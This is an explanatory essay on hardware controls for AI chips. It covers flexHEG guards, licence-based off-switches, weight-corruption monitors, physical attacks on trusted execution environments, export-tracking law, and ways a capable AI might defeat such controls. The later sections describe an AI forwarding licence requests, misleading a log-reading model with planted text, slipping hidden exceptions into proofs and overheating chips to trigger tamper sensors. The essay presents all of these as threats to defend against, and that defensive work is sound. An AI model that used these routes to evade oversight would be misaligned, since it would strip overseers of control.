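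| **Updatable, 2% yearly capture** | 0.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

The fixed part becomes the better choice once the yearly chance of capture passes about 1.96 percent, almost the same as the chance of a flaw. Repair time matters much less, so it makes little difference that five weeks is optimistic. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in open-source code that most hardware makers use in their firmware. Google's team found it using AI in May 2026, and the project published its advisory on 22 October. In December, makers were still releasing corrected firmware for one model after another. The affected package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

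Better tools for finding flaws would favour the updatable part. If the yearly chance of finding a flaw rose from 2 to 10 percent, the fixed part's expected exposure would be 4.1 years and the updatable part's 0.37 years. This comparison assumes the same tools don't also help attackers capture the update route.

The calculation treats every year of exposure as equally bad, and it covers only one device. An attacker who captures the key can reach every device at once, because makers build update systems to send the same file to all their customers. If the chance of capture is 0.5 percent a year, there is a 4.9 percent chance over ten years that an attacker can take over the whole fleet. A flaw in ROM is also present in every copy of the chip, but an attacker exploiting one like checkm8 has to handle the phones one at a time. A hospital might prefer a higher chance of losing a few machines to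 a small chance of losing all of them on the same day, which would give it a reason to choose a fixed part even where the table favours updates.

### Whom does the part serve?

If the main processor can't change a part, the computer's owner usually can't either, and critics have objected to this for more than twenty years. They first objected to "trusted computing", the industry programme that produced the Trusted Platform Module. One of its features lets a computer prove to a company which software it is running. A film service could use this to refuse customers who had modified their video player. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the programme "treacherous computing" in a 2002 essay, because it could make a computer obey companies instead of its user.

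Later critics focused on the security processors inside ordinary PCs, Intel's Management Engine and AMD's Platform Security Processor. Each runs firmware that only its maker can sign, and owners can't replace it with their own. In 2017, researchers at the security company Positive Technologies found a way to run unsigned code on Intel's engine. They also found an undocumented setting that switches most of the engine off after start-up. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting in connection with a US government security programme. Ordinary buyers had no official way to use the setting.

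This criticism is strongest where the protected part has wide powers. Intel's engine can read the computer's main memory and use its network connection, so an attacker who takes it over can hide from the owner's security software. A chip that only signs payments and enforces a limit needs neither power. CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra's scope as "deliberately minimalistic". The narrow scope is mainly meant to make Caliptra easier for companies to adopt, but it also gives the owner less to worry about.

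Defenders of such hardware reply that it can't distinguish the owner from an attacker who has taken over the main processor. If the owner could turn off the protection with a command, so could malware. Defenders can also point to designs that limit the maker's power, such as the Pixel 2's rule about passwords, which protects the owner against Google's employees or anyone who coerces them.

This is a good reason to keep the controls away from the main processor, but not a good reason to deny the owner all access to them. A switch inside the case or a keypad lets a person at the machine make changes that software can't. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes another option, in which a new owner installs their own keys with the approval of the chip's creator or current owner.

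In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed an "owner override" for trusted computing. It would let someone physically at the computer make it report whatever software the owner chose. Malware couldn't use the override. A film service could no longer rely on the report to exclude modified players.

But some people need protection from the owner. A hospital that sends patient records to a rented server wants a report that the cloud company can't fake, and a government that sets updatable rules for AI chips may not want the chips' buyers to remove them. On the payment server, by contrast, the company that owns the machine would also lose the money, so it has good reason to hold one of the update keys and to insist on a way to revoke the maker's key if that key leaks.

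## How is the principle being applied to AI chips?

On an AI chip, the protected part may have to resist the chip's owner as well as the software running on it. AI accelerators are processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, and graphics processors are the most common kind. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, and only a few companies design them. Researchers who study AI regulation have therefore proposed adding hardware that checks or limits how people use these chips. In these designs, the accelerator, rather than the main processor, does the general computation that the security hardware is kept separate from.

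### Two adversaries

An AI that takes control of a server's software can send any command and write to any address that the hardware leaves open, but it needs a person's help to open the case or attach a probe. An owner can do everything the AI can, and can also take chips to a laboratory, study them for years and destroy a few hundred in the process. The payment server only had to withstand attacks through software, because the company that owned it had little reason to steal from itself. A government that wants to limit training runs has to plan for an owner who is trying to get round the limit.

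*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers four attackers: a company evading its own country's rules, a state secretly breaking a treaty, a state openly breaking one, and an outsider trying to steal a model. It doesn't consider the AI running on the chip as an attacker. Defending against a chip's owner overlaps with defending against the AI, since both can attack through software. But the most expensive parts of these designs protect mainly against people who physically tamper with the chip. A company that only wants to contain its own AI could get much of the same benefit by keeping its chips in a locked room.

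### A guard that checks the computation

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by expert physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip, and whoever sets the rules should be able to change them without new hardware. The rules could, for example, cap the arithmetic in a training run, ban certain training methods, or require a current licence.

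Petrie and Aarne divide the hardware into a guarantee processor, which checks what the accelerator is doing, and a secure enclosure, which protects against tampering. They favour placing the guarantee processor on the accelerator's data path, much as the 2021 proposal placed its watchdogs on the data bus. A promising location is the network card that connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already puts its Nitro Cards in a similar position to separate customers from the hardware.

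Encryption on this path would let the guard control which chips can work together, because a chip without the right key couldn't read the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing power this encryption would need for Nvidia's H100, which can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. They allow 75 operations for each byte, so the share of the chip's computing power needed is the number of bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

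| Traffic to encrypt | Gigabytes per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| **The accelerator's own memory** | 3,000 | 11% |
| **Neighbouring accelerators** | 900 | 3% |
| **The rest of the server and the network** | 128 | 0.5% |

A guard at the network card would be the cheapest option, but it would miss most of the traffic in the first two rows of the table. It could also request copies of the accelerator's memory, though a skilled attacker with access to the circuit board might supply false ones.

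Enforcing a cap on training requires counting arithmetic operations across many chips. Petrie and Aarne's guards keep a separate count for each accelerator and send the whole list with the data. A guard that receives a list keeps the higher of the two counts for each accelerator. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's list then has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. If each chip kept only a single total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, counting its own operations twice. At 28 bytes per accelerator, a list for a million accelerators would take up 28 megabytes.

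A developer could get around a limit on operations per training run by feeding the results of one run into the next as if they were ordinary data. To prevent this, the guards could reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had recorded its hash at least three months earlier. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine three-month waits between them, which would take more than two years.

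The guard needs more information to enforce more detailed rules. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most worth researching, the developer's software declares each operation as the accelerator performs it, and the guard recomputes a random sample. They suggest a guard about as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it rechecked one result in 192, a developer would have an even chance of being caught within about 133 false results.

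Such a log also avoids part of the problem that Rice's theorem raises, because it records what the accelerator has already done. The guard can use it to determine precise facts, such as how many operations were used to produce a model, but not whether the model will be safe.

### Rules that can change

FlexHEG departs from a simple, fixed guard. Its guarantee processor is still inert in the sense that the accelerator can't change the rules. But the processor is a general-purpose computer that runs complicated programs on data an attacker may have supplied, and Macadam wanted to keep that kind of computation out of security checks.

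AI changes faster than hardware. A circuit built in 2022 to cap training runs would not have covered a later way of improving models, letting them do more computation while they answer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of leading AI development. A fixed rule could therefore be out of date before most of the relevant chips contained it.

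One of their suggestions, which is much less inert, is to have a language model read the logs and look for disguised violations. The model would run locally so that no secrets leave the building, and it might catch tricks that a fixed rule would miss. However, the developer's software helps to write those logs, so it could include text that misleads the model, a weakness that a circuit comparing two hashes doesn't have.

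Updates would need signatures from an agreed number of parties, for example any five of seven governments, so that no single party could impose a rule. An owner might refuse to install an unwelcome update. To prevent this, the accelerator could stop working without a regularly renewed licence, and each licence could specify the oldest permitted version of the rules. With three-month licences, an owner could still ignore a new rule for up to three months.

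Owners may worry that a hostile majority could shut down their chips. Petrie and Aarne consider guaranteeing owners a minimum level of performance that no update could remove. As with other permanent parts, the drawback is that nobody could repair a flaw in this guarantee without the owner's cooperation.

### Thousands of small off-switches

A fixed design is possible if the hardware has to answer only one question: whether someone has recently authorised the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" through the accelerator. Each block controls a minor but essential circuit, such as a switch that sends data left or right. It works as follows:

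1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to 0 and generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks and sends them to an authoriser, probably through the owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each number with a private key. The signed reply is a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is part of its wiring. If the licence is valid, the block increases its allowance.
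5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches 0, the block stops its circuit.

This is a dead-man switch, so the authoriser doesn't have to send an "off" signal, which a thief could block by keeping the stolen chip in a shielded room.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence, since each licence is valid for only one number. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years. The authoriser would issue about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible numbers, so the chance that a new number matches that of any earlier licence is about 10⁻²⁵.

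The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that a compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors, and the rest of the block adds very little. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

The design is hard to defeat because it uses many security blocks. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control, whereas with a single security chip, breaking that chip would be enough. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $100,000 on each chip, which would have to pay for thousands of delicate repairs. The features on a modern AI chip are also too small for the most common circuit-editing tools to resolve.

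A mistake in the design would be much easier to exploit, because one trick might then work on every block. Petrie therefore recommends using several kinds of block with different kinds of cryptography, and one kind with none. Each block of that last kind shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and a licence has to reveal 50 bits that the block has chosen at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would have learned at most half of the bits. The eavesdropper would typically know 25 of the next 50 and have to guess the other 25. Trying all 2²⁵ possibilities at one guess a second would take about a year.

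That estimate holds only if the block keeps requesting the same 50 bits. If it chose a new set after every wrong guess, each bit would have a three-in-four chance of being right, because the attacker would know half of them and guess half of the others correctly. The chance of getting all 50 right would be 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million, and the attacker would succeed after about three weeks on average. The block should therefore repeat the same request until it receives a correct answer.

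Other weaknesses are outside the chip. A thief who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences, and nobody could replace the matching public key in the wiring of chips already sold. If someone destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips that depended on it would stop permanently. Petrie proposes dividing control of the key among several parties, keeping backups in different places, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

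The off-switch also works the same way whatever the chip is computing. An AI that took over a data centre could keep running until the allowance ran out, and it could forward the request for the next licence itself. The switch would stop the AI only if the authoriser found out about the takeover and refused the licence.

### Monitors for corrupted weights

Neither design checks whether the model on the chip is still the one its owner loaded. The BARE-AI monitor addresses this by comparing statistics from each layer of the model with their normal pattern. The attacker it guards against is usually an outsider who changes the model's weights by flipping bits in memory, for example with Rowhammer.

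Rahaman and colleagues explain why the same attack shouldn't disable the monitor. A model's weights take up so much space that they have to be stored in DRAM, which is vulnerable to Rowhammer. The monitor needs only a few kilobytes, which fit in a different kind of memory on the accelerator itself, at addresses that users' programs can't reach. The monitor is also small enough that engineers could include three copies of its detector that vote on each result, whereas three copies of a large model's weights would take up far too much memory.

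The monitor is best at finding the bit flips that do the most damage. Flipping an exponent bit can make a weight thousands of times larger, while flipping a fraction bit changes a weight of 0.5 to at most 0.75.

| Bit that changes | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| **Exponent** | 95–98% |
| **Sign** | 90–93% |
| **Fraction** | 70–75% |

On image models, BARE-AI still detected about 94 percent of attacks designed to keep the statistics it uses looking normal. It detected 91.3 percent of single random flips, with a false-alarm rate of 4.2 percent. If that rate applied to individual answers, a service that checked a million a day would get 42,000 false alarms daily.

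Repair works much better for image models than for language models. BARE-AI replaces suspicious weights with the average for their layer. This raised one image model's accuracy from 5.2 to 72.5 percent, close to its original 75.3 percent. A small Llama language model fell from 67.3 to 22 percent after 100 bit flips and recovered only to 27 percent. Stopping the service and reloading the weights from a protected copy would be better for a language model.

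The detection figures come from software that imitated the counters on a graphics card, with a detector that combined three machine-learning models. A chip would use a much smaller neural network. Rahaman and colleagues estimated that network's size and energy use, but the accuracy figures are for the larger detector. The monitor also relies on trusted firmware to configure it, so an attacker who compromised that firmware could turn it off.

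| | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switches | BARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main adversary** | Owner | Owner or thief | Outsider who corrupts memory |
| **What the hardware checks** | Computation, against a set of rules | Whether a licence is current | Whether a model's statistics look normal |
| **Who can change it** | An agreed group of signatories | Nobody, for the wiring; the authoriser controls licences | Whoever controls the trusted firmware |
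| **Evidence** | Design study; a prototype that measures power use | Size estimates and analysis of attacks | Software tests and chip-design estimates |

### Attacks with physical access

The quickest way to verify how people use AI chips would need no new hardware. Many server processors already offer a trusted execution environment, an area that keeps a program's data encrypted in memory and can sign a report of which software is running. Petrie and Aarne suggest using it to produce signed records of training runs. They think this might be good enough for domestic regulation but probably not against sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access. Two attacks later in 2025 required far less sophistication than their assessment suggests.

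In Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham placed a circuit board costing about $50 between a processor and its memory. The board behaved normally during the start-up checks and later misdirected some of the processor's memory requests. It defeated Intel's SGX and AMD's equivalent for virtual machines, SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory. The attack worked without breaking the encryption, because the processor couldn't check whether the encrypted data it got back was current or came from the right address.

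TrustGuard's tree of cryptographic tags and Timelock Drive's counters are meant to prevent this kind of substitution. Intel's first version of SGX had a similar tree, which protected only a small area of memory. Intel left the tree out of its later server processors so that they could protect much more memory.

A team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. It works on newer DDR5 memory, uses equipment that costs less than $1,000, and only reads memory traffic, without changing it. The processor encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way each time, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeated values. The team used this to recover the private keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports. On AMD processors, it recovered signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine, but not the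 key that signs AMD's reports.

With one of the Intel keys, an attacker can produce a convincing report about software that isn't running. The team also used forged reports to defeat Nvidia's version of the protection, Confidential Computing, so that AI work appeared to be running in a protected environment when it wasn't. A developer could forge reports in the same way to hide a training run from a regulator.

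Intel and AMD replied that these features aren't meant to withstand such physical attacks, and AMD said it had no plans to release a fix. That limit is reasonable for cloud customers who trust the provider's building and staff, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because the party the regulator most suspects owns the building. An AI confined to software couldn't carry out either attack without a person to plug in the equipment.

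### Sealing the chip

A secure enclosure would make it much harder to attach such equipment, but it has to contain everything the guard relies on. TEE.fail attacked the memory of the server's ordinary processor, so sealing only the accelerator wouldn't have stopped it.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. That may deter a company or state that wants to cheat in secret, but not a state that has expelled the inspectors. A tamper-responding enclosure automatically erases its keys or disables the chip when it detects an attack. A fine mesh of wires runs through its walls, and a cut changes the mesh's electrical properties. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, voltage changes or unusual temperatures.

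Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable the chip. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, many one-time fuses could change permanently, or a layer of nanothermite could burn part of the surface. The sensors need a battery, and an attacker might wait for it to run down, so the 2024 memo suggests a circuit that uses power to keep the nanothermite from igniting. Losing power would then destroy the chip. This removes the attacker's easiest option, but a battery that ran down in a warehouse would also destroy an innocent customer's hardware.

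The sensors also give an attacker a new way to do damage. Software can heat a chip by making it work hard, and the makers would have to ensure that this never looked like tampering. Otherwise an AI or an intruder could destroy thousands of accelerators without touching them.

IBM has sold coprocessors in tamper-responding cases for decades. According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices on sale in 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, had the highest rating under the US government's standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures, and they couldn't estimate the cost per chip.

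Heat makes these enclosures hard to fit to AI chips. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and a sealed box would trap it. If the protective layer sits between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside the box, air or liquid has to cross the boundary, and a probe could enter through any opening. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that blocks any straight path and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. Alternatively, liquid could circulate inside the box and pass its heat through the wall to a second loop outside.

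Sealing a whole rack of servers would be easier, but racks need repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, about 0.2 per accelerator per year. At that rate, a rack of 72 would have about 14 a year. If one in ten required opening the rack, a technician would break the seal more than once a year. The maker could include spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place, though that would raise the price.

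### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

US lawmakers are considering a much simpler measure than flexHEG or an off-switch. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to detect the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Locations could be verified through inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

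A location signal works by timing a chip's reply, since nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server in Singapore could send a random number to a chip, which would sign it and send it back. If the reply arrived within 10 milliseconds, the signal could have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip would have to be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That would rule out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer. However, someone who extracted the chip's private key could answer from Singapore while the chip worked in Shanghai, so the check works only if the key is well protected.

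The act doesn't require separate hardware. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to impose the requirement. One permitted option is "periodic" audits of the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could prepare for predictable visits by moving chips around. Unannounced inspections would be a better test and would need no change to the chips.

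The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

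Nvidia argued publicly against built-in controls in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible backdoors in its H20 chip. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have them. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would try to use any such control, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government promoted that encryption chip in the 1990s so that officials could decrypt people's calls, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber also rejected comparing such controls to tools that find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use those tools.

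The argument is strong against an off-switch with one key. A thief could use the key to unlock stolen chips, and a saboteur who destroyed it could disable everyone else's chips. Requiring several parties to sign reduces the risk of theft but makes it easier for a few of them to withhold a licence. The argument is much weaker against a chip that only answers location requests, because an attacker who controlled the requests could learn where the chip was but couldn't turn it off.

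Nvidia already has considerable power over its customers' chips, because the chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Petrie and Aarne think that new firmware could make existing accelerators require regular authorisation. Owners would have to install this firmware, so it wouldn't be a hidden kill switch. But customers already depend on the security of Nvidia's signing keys. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because buyers in China and elsewhere may avoid chips that the US government could disable.

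In 2026, supporters of the act tried to attach it to the annual US defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. Beijing objected in July that the measures threatened global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include them, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of the other two measures would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.

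On 8 December, negotiators released the text of a defence bill that includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers of Congress still had to vote on it. If the final law keeps the committee's wording, the Commerce Department will decide whether exported chips need new security hardware or only new software and more inspections.

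## What more could a highly capable AI do against such a separation?

A highly capable AI could find mistakes in the protected part faster than people can, exploit physical effects that the designers never considered, or interfere with the hardware before anyone installs it. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* assumes that human experts could do anything a superintelligence could, but that it might take them centuries. If so, the main danger is the AI's speed and persistence, and it might quickly find a flaw that would take people decades to find.

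### Faster searches for flaws

AI has already found old flaws in firmware, including the 18-year-old one in code that most hardware makers use. Attackers are trying to do the same. Google Cloud describes some who told an AI model to act as a security expert and check a router's files for flaws that would let them run code without logging in. Their targets included firmware from the router maker TP-Link. Others experimented with a plug-in that gave Claude a knowledge base of more than 85,000 entries. These attempts don't show how often the method works. Engineers write chip designs as text, in languages such as Verilog, so AI should be able to search those for flaws too. There are fewer public results for chips, partly because most makers keep their designs secret.

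Cryptography provides the clearest evidence. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) explains that cryptography suits automated search because a program can immediately test any proposed attack, for example by checking whether a guessed key decrypts the message. On hard problems, language models still need specialised solvers and large computers to make progress.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported two results from Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affects systems in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other is a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

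Two records followed in September. RSA's security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers multiplied to make a key. A team at Cognition used its coding agent, Devin, to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit test number. This took about three weeks and $400,000 of computing, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). Sixteen days later, another AI-assisted project factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number. Both projects used a well-known method, and the AI contributed engineering rather than new mathematics. The same paper estimates that a 1,024-bit key would now cost about $30 million to break, while 2,048-bit keys remain about 100 billion times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

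### Forging a signature without the key

Google DeepMind's work on old RSA signatures, announced in November 2026, is relevant to security chips because the attacker never needs the private key. RSA signs a number *m* by computing *s* = *m*ᵈ mod *N*, where *d* is the private key and "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by the public number *N*. Anyone can check the signature by computing *s*ᵉ mod *N* with a second public number, *e*, which should equal *m*.

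In this basic form, the product of two signatures is a valid signature on the product of the two numbers. Take *N* = 55, *e* = 3 and *d* = 27. The signature on 2 is 18 and the signature on 3 is 42. Their product is 756, which leaves a remainder of 41 when divided by 55, and 41 is the correct signature on 6. Someone who has gotten a chip to sign 2 and 3 can therefore forge its signature on 6.

Real systems add fixed bytes, called padding, to each message so that the product of two valid messages is almost never valid. DeepMind's agents, working under human guidance, found that padding stops helping once the attacker controls about half of the block the chip signs, according to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026). In an attack on a 1,024-bit key, the attacker has the chip sign about four billion chosen blocks, then combines the signatures into one for a message the chip never received.

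*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) gives the computing resources used in DeepMind's demonstration and in another team's experiment with the same key, reported in September. A core-year is the work that one processor core does in a year.

| | September team | DeepMind's agents | Factoring the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing** | 1,380 core-years | 391 core-years | 500,000 to 1 million core-years |
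| **Time taken** | 5 months | 3.2 days | Not attempted |
| **Signing device** | Hardware module | Software imitation | None needed |

If the September team was computing for the whole five months, it used about 3,300 cores on average, while DeepMind used about 45,000. Most of the time saved therefore came from using more machines. The agents' work is still impressive, because two of them wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed the errors without a person debugging the program.

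DeepMind also proposed two methods that nobody has run at full scale. One should reduce the computation needed for forgery about 1,600-fold when the attacker controls only a 32-byte hash. The other should reduce the computation needed to break each additional 1,024-bit key about 30-fold when the attacker breaks many keys at once. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. However, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique from September, apparently the same one, that lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses.

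A security chip can defeat this attack with simple rules. The payment server's chip should compute the hash itself from the amount and the payee, because the attack only works if the caller can choose the block that the chip signs. Limiting the signing rate would also help, since four billion requests take 46 days at 1,000 signatures a second and 127 years at one a second.

### Signature checks that nobody can replace

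A new attack on a cipher is more serious for a chip than for a web browser, because the browser's maker can switch ciphers in an update, but nobody can change a signature check in ROM. Confidence in a cipher comes from years of failed attempts to break it, and *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that people must keep reassessing that confidence as AI improves.

Even the newest cryptographic standards are open to reassessment. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards are meant to resist quantum computers and rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that nobody could carry out the attack, because it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Anthropic said the attack nevertheless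 lowered long-term confidence in lattices of this kind.

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) attributes the warning to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly to the new algorithms. *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the government's call to upgrade.

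The NSA also warned that buyers who neglect quantum-resistant protection now may have to replace hardware later. A panel of cryptographers that reviewed Anthropic's results recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery can't break them all. This is good advice for ROM, and the payment server's chip could follow it by requiring two signatures on every update, one based on lattices and one based only on a hash function. The second check would add code to the ROM, and that code could contain mistakes.

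The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), sees the timing as an advantage because the world is choosing new algorithms now. AI can find the weak ones before most devices depend on them, and people can have more confidence in the ones that survive.

### Proving that a small guard is correct

Defenders can use the same tools to search their own designs first, and this works much better for a small guard. Suppose programmers leave one exploitable flaw in every 1,000 lines, and the maker's AI has the same fixed chance of finding each flaw before release. The table gives the chance that no flaw remains.

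| Chance of finding each flaw | 2,000 lines (2 flaws) | 200,000 lines (200 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 81% | Less than one in a billion |
| **99%** | 98% | 13% |

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those a search might miss. In 2022, Anish Athalye, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented Knox, a system for proving that small security devices have no exploitable flaws in their hardware or software. They verified three devices. One of these, which generates one-time login codes, had 2,950 lines of Verilog and 360 lines of ordinary code. Its specification was ten lines long, apart from the standard formula for the codes.

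Another of the three devices releases a secret to anyone who enters the right PIN, and locks after too many wrong guesses. A device like this can meet its specification and still leak information through how long it takes to respond. If it checked a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stopped at the first wrong digit, a slightly later refusal would mean that more digits were right. Without a limit on guesses, an attacker could then find the PIN in at most 40 attempts instead of 10,000.

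Knox rules out such leaks by comparing the device with an imaginary emulator. The emulator has no access to the secret and can only ask the specification for answers that any user could get. Let *w* be any sequence of signals on the input wires, one for each tick of the clock. The proof establishes that

Device(*w*) = Emulator(*w*) for every *w*,

where each side is the complete sequence of output signals. An attacker who can't distinguish the device from the emulator can't learn anything from the device that the specification doesn't allow. This includes the timing of the answers, because the two sides must match at every tick. The proof also establishes that the device does its job when someone uses it properly.

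A 2024 follow-up, Parfait, is closer to the payment server. Athalye and colleagues verified a certificate-signing device, with 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of Verilog, against a 40-line specification.

Knox's guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker uses only the digital wires. The proof doesn't cover someone who measures the chip's power use, shines a laser at it or disturbs its voltage.
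- The manufactured chip does exactly what the Verilog describes at every tick.
- The specification states the right rule.
- The software that checks the proof is correct.

Proofs used to be too expensive for most products. In 2009, a team in Australia finished verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, after roughly 20 person-years of work on the proof and its tools. AI is changing this quickly. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of machine-checked proof for the core cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal, down to the processor's instructions.

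A program can check the three million lines of proof, but a person still has to read the statement they prove. Anthropic published its lattice results with proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. Relying on AI models for that comparison is risky when the guard's purpose is to contain an AI. A hostile model could supply a valid proof that the payment limit holds "unless command 7F arrives", and the exception might go unnoticed. A person can read a 40-line specification carefully in an afternoon, which is another reason to keep the guard simple.

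### Circuits that use unexpected physics

A proof about Verilog treats each signal as a 0 or a 1, but a real circuit also responds to temperature, radio waves and neighbouring circuits. Two experiments show that an automated search can use such effects without anyone intending it.

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson had a computer evolve the circuit on an FPGA instead of designing it himself. The computer began with 50 random configurations for a block of 100 cells. It loaded each one onto the chip, measured how well the output separated the tones, and made the next generation by copying and altering the best ones. After about 5,000 generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly, even though it had no clock to measure time with.

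Some of the cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit stopped working properly when Thompson disabled them. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or some other electrical effect. When Thompson moved the same configuration to another part of the chip, it performed worse and needed further evolution to recover.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described using a similar search to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the evolved circuits was a radio that amplified emissions from a nearby computer instead of generating its own signal, using the tracks on the circuit board as its aerial. The search rewarded a steady signal at the output, regardless of its source.

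An AI on the main processor might discover that some pattern of activity heats or disturbs the security chip in a useful way. But the conditions in these experiments were much easier. Thompson's search could rewire the circuit, and it got a score after each of its 250,000 trials (50 configurations in each of 5,000 generations). An AI on the payment server can't rewire the security chip. It can choose only which programs run nearby and what goes into the mailbox, and it usually can't tell from the chip's answers whether an attempt came close.

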